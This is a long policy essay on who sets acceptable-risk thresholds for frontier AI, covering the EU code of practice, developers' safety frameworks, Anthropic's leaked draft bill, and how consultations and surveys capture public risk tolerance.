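Because the code is voluntary, developers could threaten not to sign it. American companies that dislike a binding rule can sue after it is finished, but with the code they could apply pressure while the drafters were still writing. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters had to concede enough to get them to sign.

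Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission overestimated the threat of companies refusing to sign. It could have given the code official force without their consent, and companies that refused would still have had to obey the AI Act. They argue that some people in the EU treated signatures as the measure of success, which let companies use a refusal as leverage.

The politics of 2025 made refusals more damaging. The Commission was trying to cut red tape and make Europe a leading AI continent, which left the code in what EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, calls a "challenging political situation". After criticism from Meta and Google in February, Virkkunen promised the code would not create "any extra burden". Euronews (2025) reported that the US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Developers could benefit from this pressure even on points they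 had never raised with the drafters.

When the Commission published the final text, Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The drafters answered their critics more by explaining individual changes than by responding generally to the charge of privileged access. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

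Industry was not satisfied either. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) found the final code simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but still wanted much less bureaucracy and changes to the code's "very comprehensive but vaguely worded" testing duties. The complaint about vague wording is partly about the same flexibility that lets developers define acceptable risk. A vague duty gives a company more freedom but less certainty that a regulator will accept what it has done.

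### Enforcement since August 2026

That uncertainty has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Before releasing a model, signatories must send the AI Office a report with a detailed justification for judging its risks acceptable. If officials reject a justification, they will in effect be setting a limit on risk. They could do so in confidential exchanges with one developer at a time, without the written comments and working groups that produced the code.

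Methods for testing models are also still under discussion, and in 2026 the AI Office called for experts on embedded evaluations. The level of acceptable risk could become a public question again. Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so officials could still try to introduce the kind of common limit that the second draft would have allowed. The code does not require them to consult anyone before they write the guidance.

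## Where do developers write the thresholds themselves?

The EU code lets each developer define acceptable risk, and most leading developers had published their own thresholds before the code was finished. Almost none of their frameworks describes asking the public or a regulator what the limit should be. California can now fine developers for breaking their own frameworks. In 2026 Anthropic also drafted a federal bill, with harm figures taken from Californian law.

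### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. In its framework, each company was to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it had decided on them and give specific examples. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below the thresholds.

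The companies said thresholds should be defined "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". This leaves each company to decide whom it trusts and when a government's input is appropriate. The public appears only in the final commitment. There, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing their risks and frameworks, so a company could meet this commitment by reporting that it consulted none of them.

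At the same summit, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. If governments had finished first, companies would have had a common limit to apply. But the companies' deadline was less than a year away, and in September 2026 the UN's human rights chief was still calling for agreed red lines.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts twelve companies that had published frameworks, including two that joined after the summit. Six others, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had promised to publish one but had not done so.

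### How the frameworks define a threshold

The table shows how five leading developers describe the harm or capability they want to prevent. Anthropic's entry comes from its 2026 policy. The other four come from 2025 policies that the study quotes, and those companies may have changed them since.

| Developer | What the framework describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | How likely an attack may be before the risk is too high |
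| Google DeepMind | Capability levels that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" | What counts as heightened or severe |
| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a listed scenario, such as automated hacking of a well-protected corporate network | Whether a model counts if a rival's model can already do the same |
| OpenAI | Severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | How likely such harm may be |
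| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Any tolerance for losing control of a model |

None of the twelve companies stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, so none had published a full risk threshold. The harm figures also differ widely. A cyberattack causing $20 billion in damage would be far above xAI's figure and far below OpenAI's. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would not require it to act on a model capable of such an attack, though it might still do so because it also has capability thresholds.

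Some thresholds are precise. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is met when a generational advance takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Only someone with detailed records of how fast a company's models improve could check this.

Developers can also change their thresholds without consulting anyone. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. This does not prove that Grok 4 was the reason, but xAI did not have to publish one. A US agency would normally have to go through notice and comment to drop a number from a binding rule.

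Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a threshold for models that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. In the September 2025 version, the threshold is only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". By contrast, in February 2026 Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Readers could at least judge that reasoning, although they had no formal role in the decision.

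Several frameworks also tie a developer's limit to its competitors' behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. Anthropic reasoned that its model would then add little to the total risk, and promised to press the US government for regulation if this happened. The Frontier Model Forum has defended this kind of flexibility because a fixed limit could penalise the more careful company. But the total risk can keep rising, as it can under other tests of marginal risk.

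### Which companies asked anyone else?

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The second column of scores covers how each company defines its risk tolerance and turns it into thresholds.

| Company | Overall score | Defining and applying risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
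| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

One criterion measures whether a company sought outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on "relevant high-quality research" and on information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public or a regulator. The researchers report that scores were otherwise "almost universally" 0%.

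The overall ranking deserves some caution. SaferAI took its criteria, which it calls aspirational, from its own earlier work. It also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Another group's ratings put Meta far below Google DeepMind. The study gives companies credit for having a threshold, even one that is much too high.

The finding on outside input is more reliable because it takes less judgement to check whether a framework describes a consultation. Companies may have talked to their governments privately without recording it, but in Seoul they had promised to explain how they decided on their thresholds. A framework without that explanation falls short of the promise even if the conversations took place.

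Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a developer can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to stop training when a model passes a named test is much easier to enforce than a promise to "consider" stopping, so the law may discourage companies from making precise commitments.

### Anthropic's draft bill

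On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. It also mentions critics who accused technology firms of dictating acceptable body counts.

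The figures match those in SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had taken the threshold directly from California law.

But the two texts use the figures for different purposes. SB 53 is mainly about transparency, so its figures help determine which risks developers must assess and report on. In the draft bill, the figures determine when the government can stop a model. Anthropic also replaced "material" with "imminent". A model that helped someone begin a two-year project to build a biological weapon might pose a material risk but not an imminent one.

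Neither text gives a probability. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of killing 40 people, and another has a 1% chance of killing 5,000. The expected toll is 36 deaths for the first and 50 for the second. The first model could not be blocked over those deaths, however certain they were. The second could be blocked only if a judge thought a 1% chance was a "foreseeable, imminent risk". The courts would therefore set the part of the threshold that expresses risk tolerance.

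It is unclear who first suggested the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of the governor's expert working group. Anthropic endorsed the bill and credited Wiener and the working group. Its endorsement does not show that it chose the figures, so it seems more likely that a developer reused the legislature's figures than that it came up with them.

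### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. In the table, the information on the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models comes from CFO Dive, and the rest comes from Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
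|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Department, after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | A federal court, if the department asks |
| Who can evaluate models | Evaluators who meet licensing standards | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

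Most of this criticism is about who measures the risk and what happens next, not the 50-person figure. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. A stricter casualty figure would achieve little if the evaluator had a reason not to look carefully.

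Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected to the court test. Judges would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require them to consider the harm from leaving it available. This may matter less than Calvin suggests, because the judge would already have to find that the model posed an imminent risk of mass harm. Still, the statute would list harms for a developer's lawyers to cite but none for the government's.

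Hashim also says Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and automated AI research.

An Anthropic spokesperson at first described the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a fuller reply from Cimino. He said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. He defended making the government go to court as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

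According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic called the bill's section on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Chief executive Dario Amodei said in December that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

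Like Anthropic, OpenAI offered Congress a plan. It published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Unlike Anthropic's draft, the blueprint was public from the start, so anyone could criticise it before a legislator adopted it.

### Does the first draft anchor the debate?

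Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, worried that Anthropic had offered its draft as a "template or anchor". An anchor is an early figure that pulls later ones towards it, even if there was little reason to choose it. If Congress began from that text, advocates might spend months winning back protections that another draft would have included from the start.

The harm figures are the best evidence for this. Mowshowitz describes them as a compromise between worried people who wanted lower thresholds and companies that wanted higher ones. Cimino defended them by citing their origin and did not argue that 50 was the right number. A figure one legislature reached by bargaining had become an "existing standard" in the next negotiation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly finds that the core elements of state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill.

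Other details have changed quickly. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Anthropic made concessions on state laws within four days of its draft leaking. In Europe, the Commission raised its proposed compute threshold tenfold, and the code's drafters dropped discrimination from the compulsory list after including it twice. The FRONTIER Act predates the Anthropic leak by three months, so Congress already had another text to start from.

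On this evidence, a first draft has little influence on details that organised groups contest, though it may have more on the choices they don't contest. For example, SB 53 and Anthropic's draft both define catastrophe by deaths, injuries and financial damage, and the argument in October was about how to prevent such events.

Reusing a figure doesn't prove anchoring either. A drafter might choose 50 people because companies already report on that basis and a second definition would cause confusion. A better test would compare later bills from offices that received Anthropic's text with those from offices that did not. Researchers could also search those bills for Anthropic's wording, as others have done with comments on financial rules.

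The leak makes that test possible but also distorts it, because publicity brought opposition that a confidential draft would have avoided. Semafor reports that AI companies and advocacy groups have been giving Senate staff feedback on another bill whose text is not public, so the public cannot yet object to any threshold in it. This is like the early contact between industry and the EPA, except that advocacy groups are also taking part.

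Safety advocates, like developers, try to set the starting point. Hashim, in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, argues that every strict state law strengthens safety advocates' bargaining position in federal talks. If so, an early text helps whoever gets it adopted, and a company's main advantage is that it has the money to write one.

### The case for and against developer drafting

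Developers see test results before release and can tell which capabilities are improving fastest. An official could hardly have written OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement without the company's help. But this knowledge is useful mainly for measuring a risk, and is not a reason to define severe harm as starting at thousands of deaths rather than 50.

Developers can also move faster than legislatures. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, almost two years before the EU's duties for the most capable models took effect. Governments and other companies then had a working example to study.

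Speed is a weaker argument now that some governments have acted. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that when Amodei called for the slowdown in September 2026, much of what he described had been binding in the EU for a year. Amodei did go further in one respect, by promising outside evaluators desks inside Anthropic and the freedom to publish their findings.

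The main objection is that a developer collects much of the profit from a lenient limit while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose releasing a model now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that causes $500 billion in damage, and a few more months of testing would remove that risk. The expected damage is $500 million, so if the delay costs $200 million in total, the testing is worth it for society. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that. Even if it had to pay for the damage, its expected loss would be at most $100 million, and it would save money by releasing the model now.

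Even if the company's managers are honest and careful, they could estimate the risk correctly and still choose a looser limit than the people exposed to it would. Larger benefits to users from an early release would change the calculation, but the developer has not asked those users either.

Reputation, fear of regulation and staff convictions can all push a developer towards stricter limits. Developers also disagree with one another. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* that Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over a bill that would require independent evaluators to assess models every four months. But a company can gain from outside checks if it already does most of the work and its rivals do not, so its support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule sets the limit where the public would.

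## Can a consultation capture different tolerances for risk?

An open consultation can show that people accept very different levels of risk, and sometimes why, but not how many people accept each level, because respondents select themselves. Regulators in other industries have mostly set limits without asking the public for a number. Survey researchers have rarely asked for one on AI either, but the limited evidence suggests that many people would refuse risks far smaller than those some AI company leaders say they expect.

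### How regulators choose a level

Most regulators copy someone else's limit. Koessler and colleagues found that many use the same figure for an individual's yearly risk of death, 1 in a million. Copying is quick and easy to defend, but a copied number can rest on old assumptions. The US nuclear safety goals say that a plant should add less than 0.1% to people's background risk of an early death or fatal cancer. According to the forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, analysts converted this percentage into absolute figures using American data from the 1980s, and nobody has updated the baseline since. The nuclear limit also reflects a judgement about what electricity is worth, which anyone using the limit for AI would be adopting too.

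Cost-benefit analysis starts from the activity itself. Suppose releasing a model brings benefits worth B unless it leads to a catastrophe costing C, which happens with probability p. The release has a positive expected value as long as

p < B / (B + C)

With benefits of $100 billion and a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the limit on its probability is about 1 in 100. If the analyst puts a higher value on the lives lost and counts the catastrophe as a $100 trillion loss, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,000, and no test of the model can show which value is right.

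Koessler and colleagues found few regulators who systematically weigh benefits against risks. The main exception is shipping, where regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery that anyone can use for free may earn its developer nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies cost-benefit reasoning to the whole economy to work out how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. But that planner has a single tolerance for risk, so the analysis doesn't capture the different tolerances within a population.

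Regulators can also ask experts. That makes sense for estimating p, but experts have no special knowledge of how other people value B and C.

Another approach is to infer tolerance from behaviour. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities such as skiing and flying with the money people spent on or earned from them. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them, and that the acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from a technology with twice the benefit.

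These "revealed preferences" are only informative if people know the risks and have a real alternative. AI company leaders illustrate the problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned probabilities of doom of about 10–25% while continuing to build AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Their behaviour could reflect an extraordinary tolerance for risk, or a belief that stopping alone would barely reduce the danger because rivals would build the same systems anyway. Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown fits the second explanation.

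In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and said how much safer each would have to be to become acceptable. The participants thought many of the 30 were already too risky, which undermines Starr's assumption that people accept whatever they currently live with. "Stated preferences" like these also have a weakness, because people can demand more safety in a questionnaire without giving anything up for it.

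### Control, dread and social position

Fischhoff and colleagues also asked whether people chose each risk, could control it and dreaded it. In a 1987 review of this line of research, Slovic reported that dread best predicted how strictly people wanted a hazard regulated. Dread here includes feeling a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths much more closely. The public and experts can therefore disagree about a technology even when they expect the same number of deaths.

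A limit on expected deaths treats 1,000 separate deaths from a chatbot's bad medical advice as equal to one attack that kills 1,000 people. Some regulators already don't rely on a simple count of deaths. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, according to Koessler and colleagues.

Perceptions of risk also vary with social position. In a 1994 study of about 1,500 Americans, James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white men rated environmental and health hazards as less risky than white women or people of colour did. They suggested that white men might see less risk because they do more to create and manage technologies, and benefit more from them.

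Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, finds a similar gap between men and women. About 17% of adults wanted companies to develop AI that performs as well as skilled human experts, either through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and 64% of that group were men. Another 56% wanted it not to be built at all, or to be built only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Women and older people were more common in this group.

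The racial pattern differed from the one in 1994. The cautious group skewed white, while the enthusiasts were slightly more likely than other adults to be Black. Officials therefore can't rely on older research to work out whose tolerance for risk is missing from a consultation on AI.

People who work in AI were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%, but more of them supported heavily regulated development than any other approach. Respondents could support several approaches at once, so those who supported unrestricted development did not necessarily oppose regulation.

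### What probability of catastrophe would people accept?

Most polls on AI measure concern or support for policies, not how much risk people would tolerate. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them, by a margin that depends on the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

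People's worry about a risk, their estimate of it and their political priorities also don't always match. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The poll suggests that people can think a disaster is likely without demanding action, though the title overstates this, since they may care about the danger but doubt that politicians can do anything about it.

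An Australian survey of 933 people came closer to measuring tolerance for risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Refusing a 1% risk is very cautious. Someone with 40 years left who cares only about the expected length of their own life should accept any risk of immediate death below one in three in exchange for living 60 years, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years is worth 40 years on average. People who refused at 1% may have been thinking of their children or of humanity as a whole, or they may not have believed in the benefits. Their answer also covers only one level of risk, since some might have accepted 1 in 1,000 and others none.

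Four-fifths of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. This shows they were willing to wait for a large reduction in risk, but not that they would accept the remaining 0.5%.

In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. If everyone who did not refuse the 1% gamble would have taken it, at least 44% of the sample would accept a 1% risk in one question and expect aviation-level safety in the other, although the first risk is 300,000 times higher. These answers may be consistent, since one question offered huge benefits and the other may have made people think of everyday products. But a regulator who asked only one of the questions would get a very different idea of what the public tolerates depending on which one it chose.

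Noetel contrasts these answers with forecasters' estimates of a 2–12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The comparison is reasonable if the public and the experts have the same harm in mind, but definitions vary widely. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under current practices. A catastrophe there could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. Someone might refuse a 1% chance of a million deaths but accept a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage. A good question would specify the harm and whether the risk is before or after safeguards, a distinction that Ziosi and colleagues describe as standard in risk management.

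Experts and the public also worry about different things. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with 100 people whom Time magazine had named as influential in AI. The public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influential group saw many benefits and emphasised regulation. Within that group, the views of academics and younger people were closer to the public's than those of older members and billionaires. Influential women and people of colour often had different views from women and people of colour in the public, so inviting a few of them to a meeting may do little to represent those groups. However, the influential group's views came from magazine interviews and the public's from an online platform, which may explain some of the differences.

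### Range and distribution

In a hypothetical population, 10% of people would accept a 1 in 100 risk of some catastrophe, 35% would accept at most 1 in 10,000, and 55% at most 1 in a million. An open consultation attracts 20 replies, mainly from the most tolerant group.

| Highest risk accepted | Population | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 12 (60%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35% | 6 (30%) |
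| 1 in a million | 55% | 2 (10%) |
| **Median** | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| **Geometric mean** | About 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The geometric mean averages the exponents of ten. For the population, this gives 0.10 × (−2) + 0.35 × (−4) + 0.55 × (−6) = −4.9, and 10^−4.9 is about 1 in 80,000. An ordinary average would give about 1 in 1,000, because the most tolerant tenth contributes nearly all of the total. The other 90% would reject that level.

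The replies include all three levels of risk tolerance found in the population, and the two strictest respondents may give reasons that officials had not considered. But the proportions are badly wrong, and the median is 10,000 times too high. If officials proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000, 18 of the 20 respondents would accept it, compared with 45% of the population.

Small consultations can also miss some tolerances for risk. If each reply has a 10% chance of coming from the strictest group, 20 replies will include nobody from that group about 12% of the time. With 45 replies, the number the OECD received, the chance is below 1%.

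Self-selection can also favour the most worried people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers had given a median of 5% in a 2023 survey. Differences in wording and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress, may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an event on existential risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

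Expert surveys have the same problem to some extent. Of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey, 2,778 took part. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

### When reweighting helps

Pollsters often correct for uneven response by giving more weight to people from groups that rarely reply. In the invented example, the regulator could reproduce the population's figures exactly by counting each of the most tolerant replies as one-sixth of a reply, each middle one as seven-sixths and each of the strictest as five and a half. But to calculate those weights, it would already need to know how tolerant the population is. In practice, it has to weight replies by characteristics it can look up, such as people's jobs.

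If the most tolerant 10% are exactly the people who work in technology, weighting by job reduces their share from 60% to 10%. The median moves to 1 in 10,000 and the geometric mean to about 1 in 18,000, which is much better but still too lenient. The strictest people still count for too little because six of the other eight replies came from the middle group. Weighting by a second characteristic that separates those two groups, such as whether people use AI at work, would fix this.

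Now suppose tolerance has nothing to do with people's jobs, and the respondents match the population exactly by job, age and sex. Every weight is 1, so the median stays at 1 in 100. The sample looks representative, but its median is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Reweighting fails when people who reply differ from otherwise similar people who don't. That seems likely here, since people with strong opinions about AI have more reason to write to a regulator.

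The small number of replies makes this worse. Under the ideal weights, the two strictest respondents would have 55% of the total weight, and the 20 replies would provide about as much information as six unweighted ones. If one of those two respondents ticked 1 in 10,000 by mistake, the median would rise a hundredfold. If neither had replied, no weighting could have represented their group. It is also unclear how to weight a letter from a trade association, which represents companies rather than a share of the population.

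### Do consultations mainly amplify developers?

The case that they do can be set out in four premises:

1. Developers send more replies, or have better access to the drafters, than the people exposed to the risk.
2. Developers want looser thresholds than those people do.
3. Officials move a threshold towards the requests they hear most often or in most detail.
4. Nothing else, such as independent advice or pressure from legislators, corrects the imbalance.

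The conclusion is that a consultation leaves the threshold closer to what developers want than it would otherwise have been.

The evidence that developers have better access is strong for the EU code, but developers did not send most of the replies in the AI consultations that have a full breakdown of respondents. Their financial interest makes it plausible that they want looser thresholds, but some have supported rules that their competitors opposed.

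American research supports the claim that officials respond to detailed, expert requests, though European studies found less of an advantage for business. The imbalance is sometimes corrected. Colorado's attorney general refused many business requests, and the EU code's drafters made outside evaluation stricter despite developers' objections.

The conclusion would not follow even if all four premises were true, because developers can lobby without a consultation. On the EPA's air pollution rules, industry submitted about 20 comments for every one from public interest groups, but its lead in private contacts before the proposal was far larger. Opening the process to everyone may therefore have reduced industry's advantage.

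If developers send many of the replies to a consultation and officials treat the replies as a sample of public opinion, the officials will overestimate how much risk people accept. The consultation could also make a threshold that developers had already secured in private look more widely supported than it is.

### Evidence, votes and expertise

Defenders of consultations have two good replies. One is that comments are evidence, not votes, so it doesn't matter who sends the most. The other is that officials should give more weight to comments from respondents who know more. How well these replies work depends on which of the four choices officials are making when they set a threshold.

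| Choice | Comments are evidence, not votes | Expertise should count |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | Partly: one comment can reveal a harm that officials missed, but not how much other people care about it | Partly: people who have suffered a harm may understand it better than engineers do |
| What level to allow | Only for estimates and reasons, not for how many people accept a given level | Only for estimating the risk, not for deciding whether it is worth taking |
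| Who measures it | Yes | Yes, but experts may have conflicts of interest |
| What happens above the level | Mostly: comments can show what safeguards cost and how well they work | Mostly, but not for deciding who should bear the cost |

Both replies are strongest on measurement. If one engineer shows that a test misses dangerous capabilities, a thousand comments praising the test do not make it any better. The replies are weaker on how much risk to permit, because a thousand people who say they would refuse a 1 in 10,000 risk are telling officials about their own tolerance for risk, which no engineer could do for them. Officials still shouldn't count these comments as votes, because the commenters selected themselves, but that is a reason to find a better sample rather than ignore the question.

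Officials who rely on self-described experts could also hear more enthusiasm for AI than officials who test what respondents know. Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do, and 79% of high scorers considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

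### Thresholds set by third parties

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to set the acceptable level of risk. Developers could still estimate the risk of each model, and a regulator would compare the estimate with a limit set in advance.

In Bryson Gillette's survey, people most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth, but people who knew the least about AI put them first.

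*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers, governments and other groups deliberate together on thresholds for "intolerable" risks. It recommends leaving a margin of safety because estimates are uncertain, and setting "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than waiting for better data. It also says thresholds should cover discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

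Raman and colleagues' own consultation seems to have affected which harms they included. Their November 2024 draft covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. They then held an online workshop with people from academia, industry, civil society and government, and collected comments by email. The February 2025 version added wider social harms. They say the feedback greatly influenced their revision, but they also cite the second draft of the EU code, which then still included discrimination as a compulsory risk.

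That workshop brought together specialists, so it provides little evidence of how much risk the wider public would accept. Raman and colleagues also chose not to draw explicit red lines, and left governments and developers to set the limits.

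## Which designs would give more people a say?

Officials who rely on an open call hear only from people who decide to answer it. They can reach others by drawing names at random, paying groups that could not otherwise take part, or going to meet the people a decision affects. They can also publish records of their meetings and explain their decisions, which makes it easier to see whose views counted but doesn't bring in anyone new. Language models complicate all of this because they reduce the effort of writing and reading comments.

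### Random-sample surveys

In a random-sample survey, officials draw names from a register, ask everyone the same questions and follow up with people who don't reply. This removes much of the self-selection that makes open consultations a poor guide to risk tolerance. With 1,000 replies, the margin of error from chance is about 3 percentage points. In the invented population where 55% of people would accept at most a 1 in a million risk, a survey of that size would almost certainly find that this group was a majority.

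People can answer a survey without having thought about the question, and the wording can change their answers a lot. A regulator can measure the effect of wording by giving random halves of the sample different versions, for example with and without a description of the benefits. If the typical answer is 1 in 1,000 in one half and 1 in a million in the other, people probably have no settled figure in mind, and officials shouldn't quote either number as the public's tolerance.

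Surveys can also collect proposals. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, had laypeople read short stories about harms from AI in the news media and suggest who should do what about them. The researchers merged similar ideas into 228 proposals, then asked other people how strongly they agreed with each one and how much priority it deserved. Participants could raise ideas that a list of fixed answers might have left out.

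### Mini-publics

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot, informed by experts and asked to deliberate. It gives people time to understand a question before they answer it.

Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI while it held the presidency of the EU's Council in 2024. It sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people at random, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). They met over three weekends between February and April and agreed on nine key messages. *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that in the first, on work, the panel wanted AI to assist people and not replace them. An announcement published by Press Club adds that participants were more worried about the environment and deepfakes than EU policy reflected. Developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out such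 harms, so the panel helped show which harms people think should count.

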